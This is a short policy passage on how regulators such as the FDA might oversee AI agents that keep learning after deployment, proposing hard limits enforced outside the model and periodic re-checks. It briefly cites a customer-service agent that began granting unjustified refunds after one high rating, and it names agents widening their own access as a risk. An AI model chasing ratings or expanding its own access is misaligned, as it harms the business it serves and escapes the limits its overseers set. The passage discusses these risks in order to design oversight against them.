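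The FDA allows devices to learn different things in different places. One of its examples is software that recommends ventilator settings for one group of patients and adapts to particular hospitals. The maker has to describe what justifies a local change and test that change. This is practical for perhaps a few hundred hospitals, but not for a million assistants that each learn from a different user.

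Regulators could instead ask companies to list the results that learning must never produce. A plan could state that nothing an agent learns may allow it to widen its own access or spend more than $1,000 without approval. Software outside the model could enforce both limits, whatever the agent had written in its notes. This would extend the boundaries that the FDA already suggests for automatic updates. An agent could still do harm within the limits, such as by giving bad advice or making a series of mistaken $900 payments, so the company would still need to monitor it.

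The FDA's August paper describes another model, based on how doctors are supervised. Doctors train, pass exams, practise under supervision and have their skills checked again later, without anyone listing in advance everything they will learn. The agency is considering a similar sequence for generative AI devices. But a doctor's bad habit mainly affects their own patients, whereas a bad update to shared weights reaches every user. Doctors also rarely change as quickly as the customer-service agent that began giving unjustified refunds after one high rating. Periodic exams for agents would therefore be more informative if companies also limited how much an agent could change between them.
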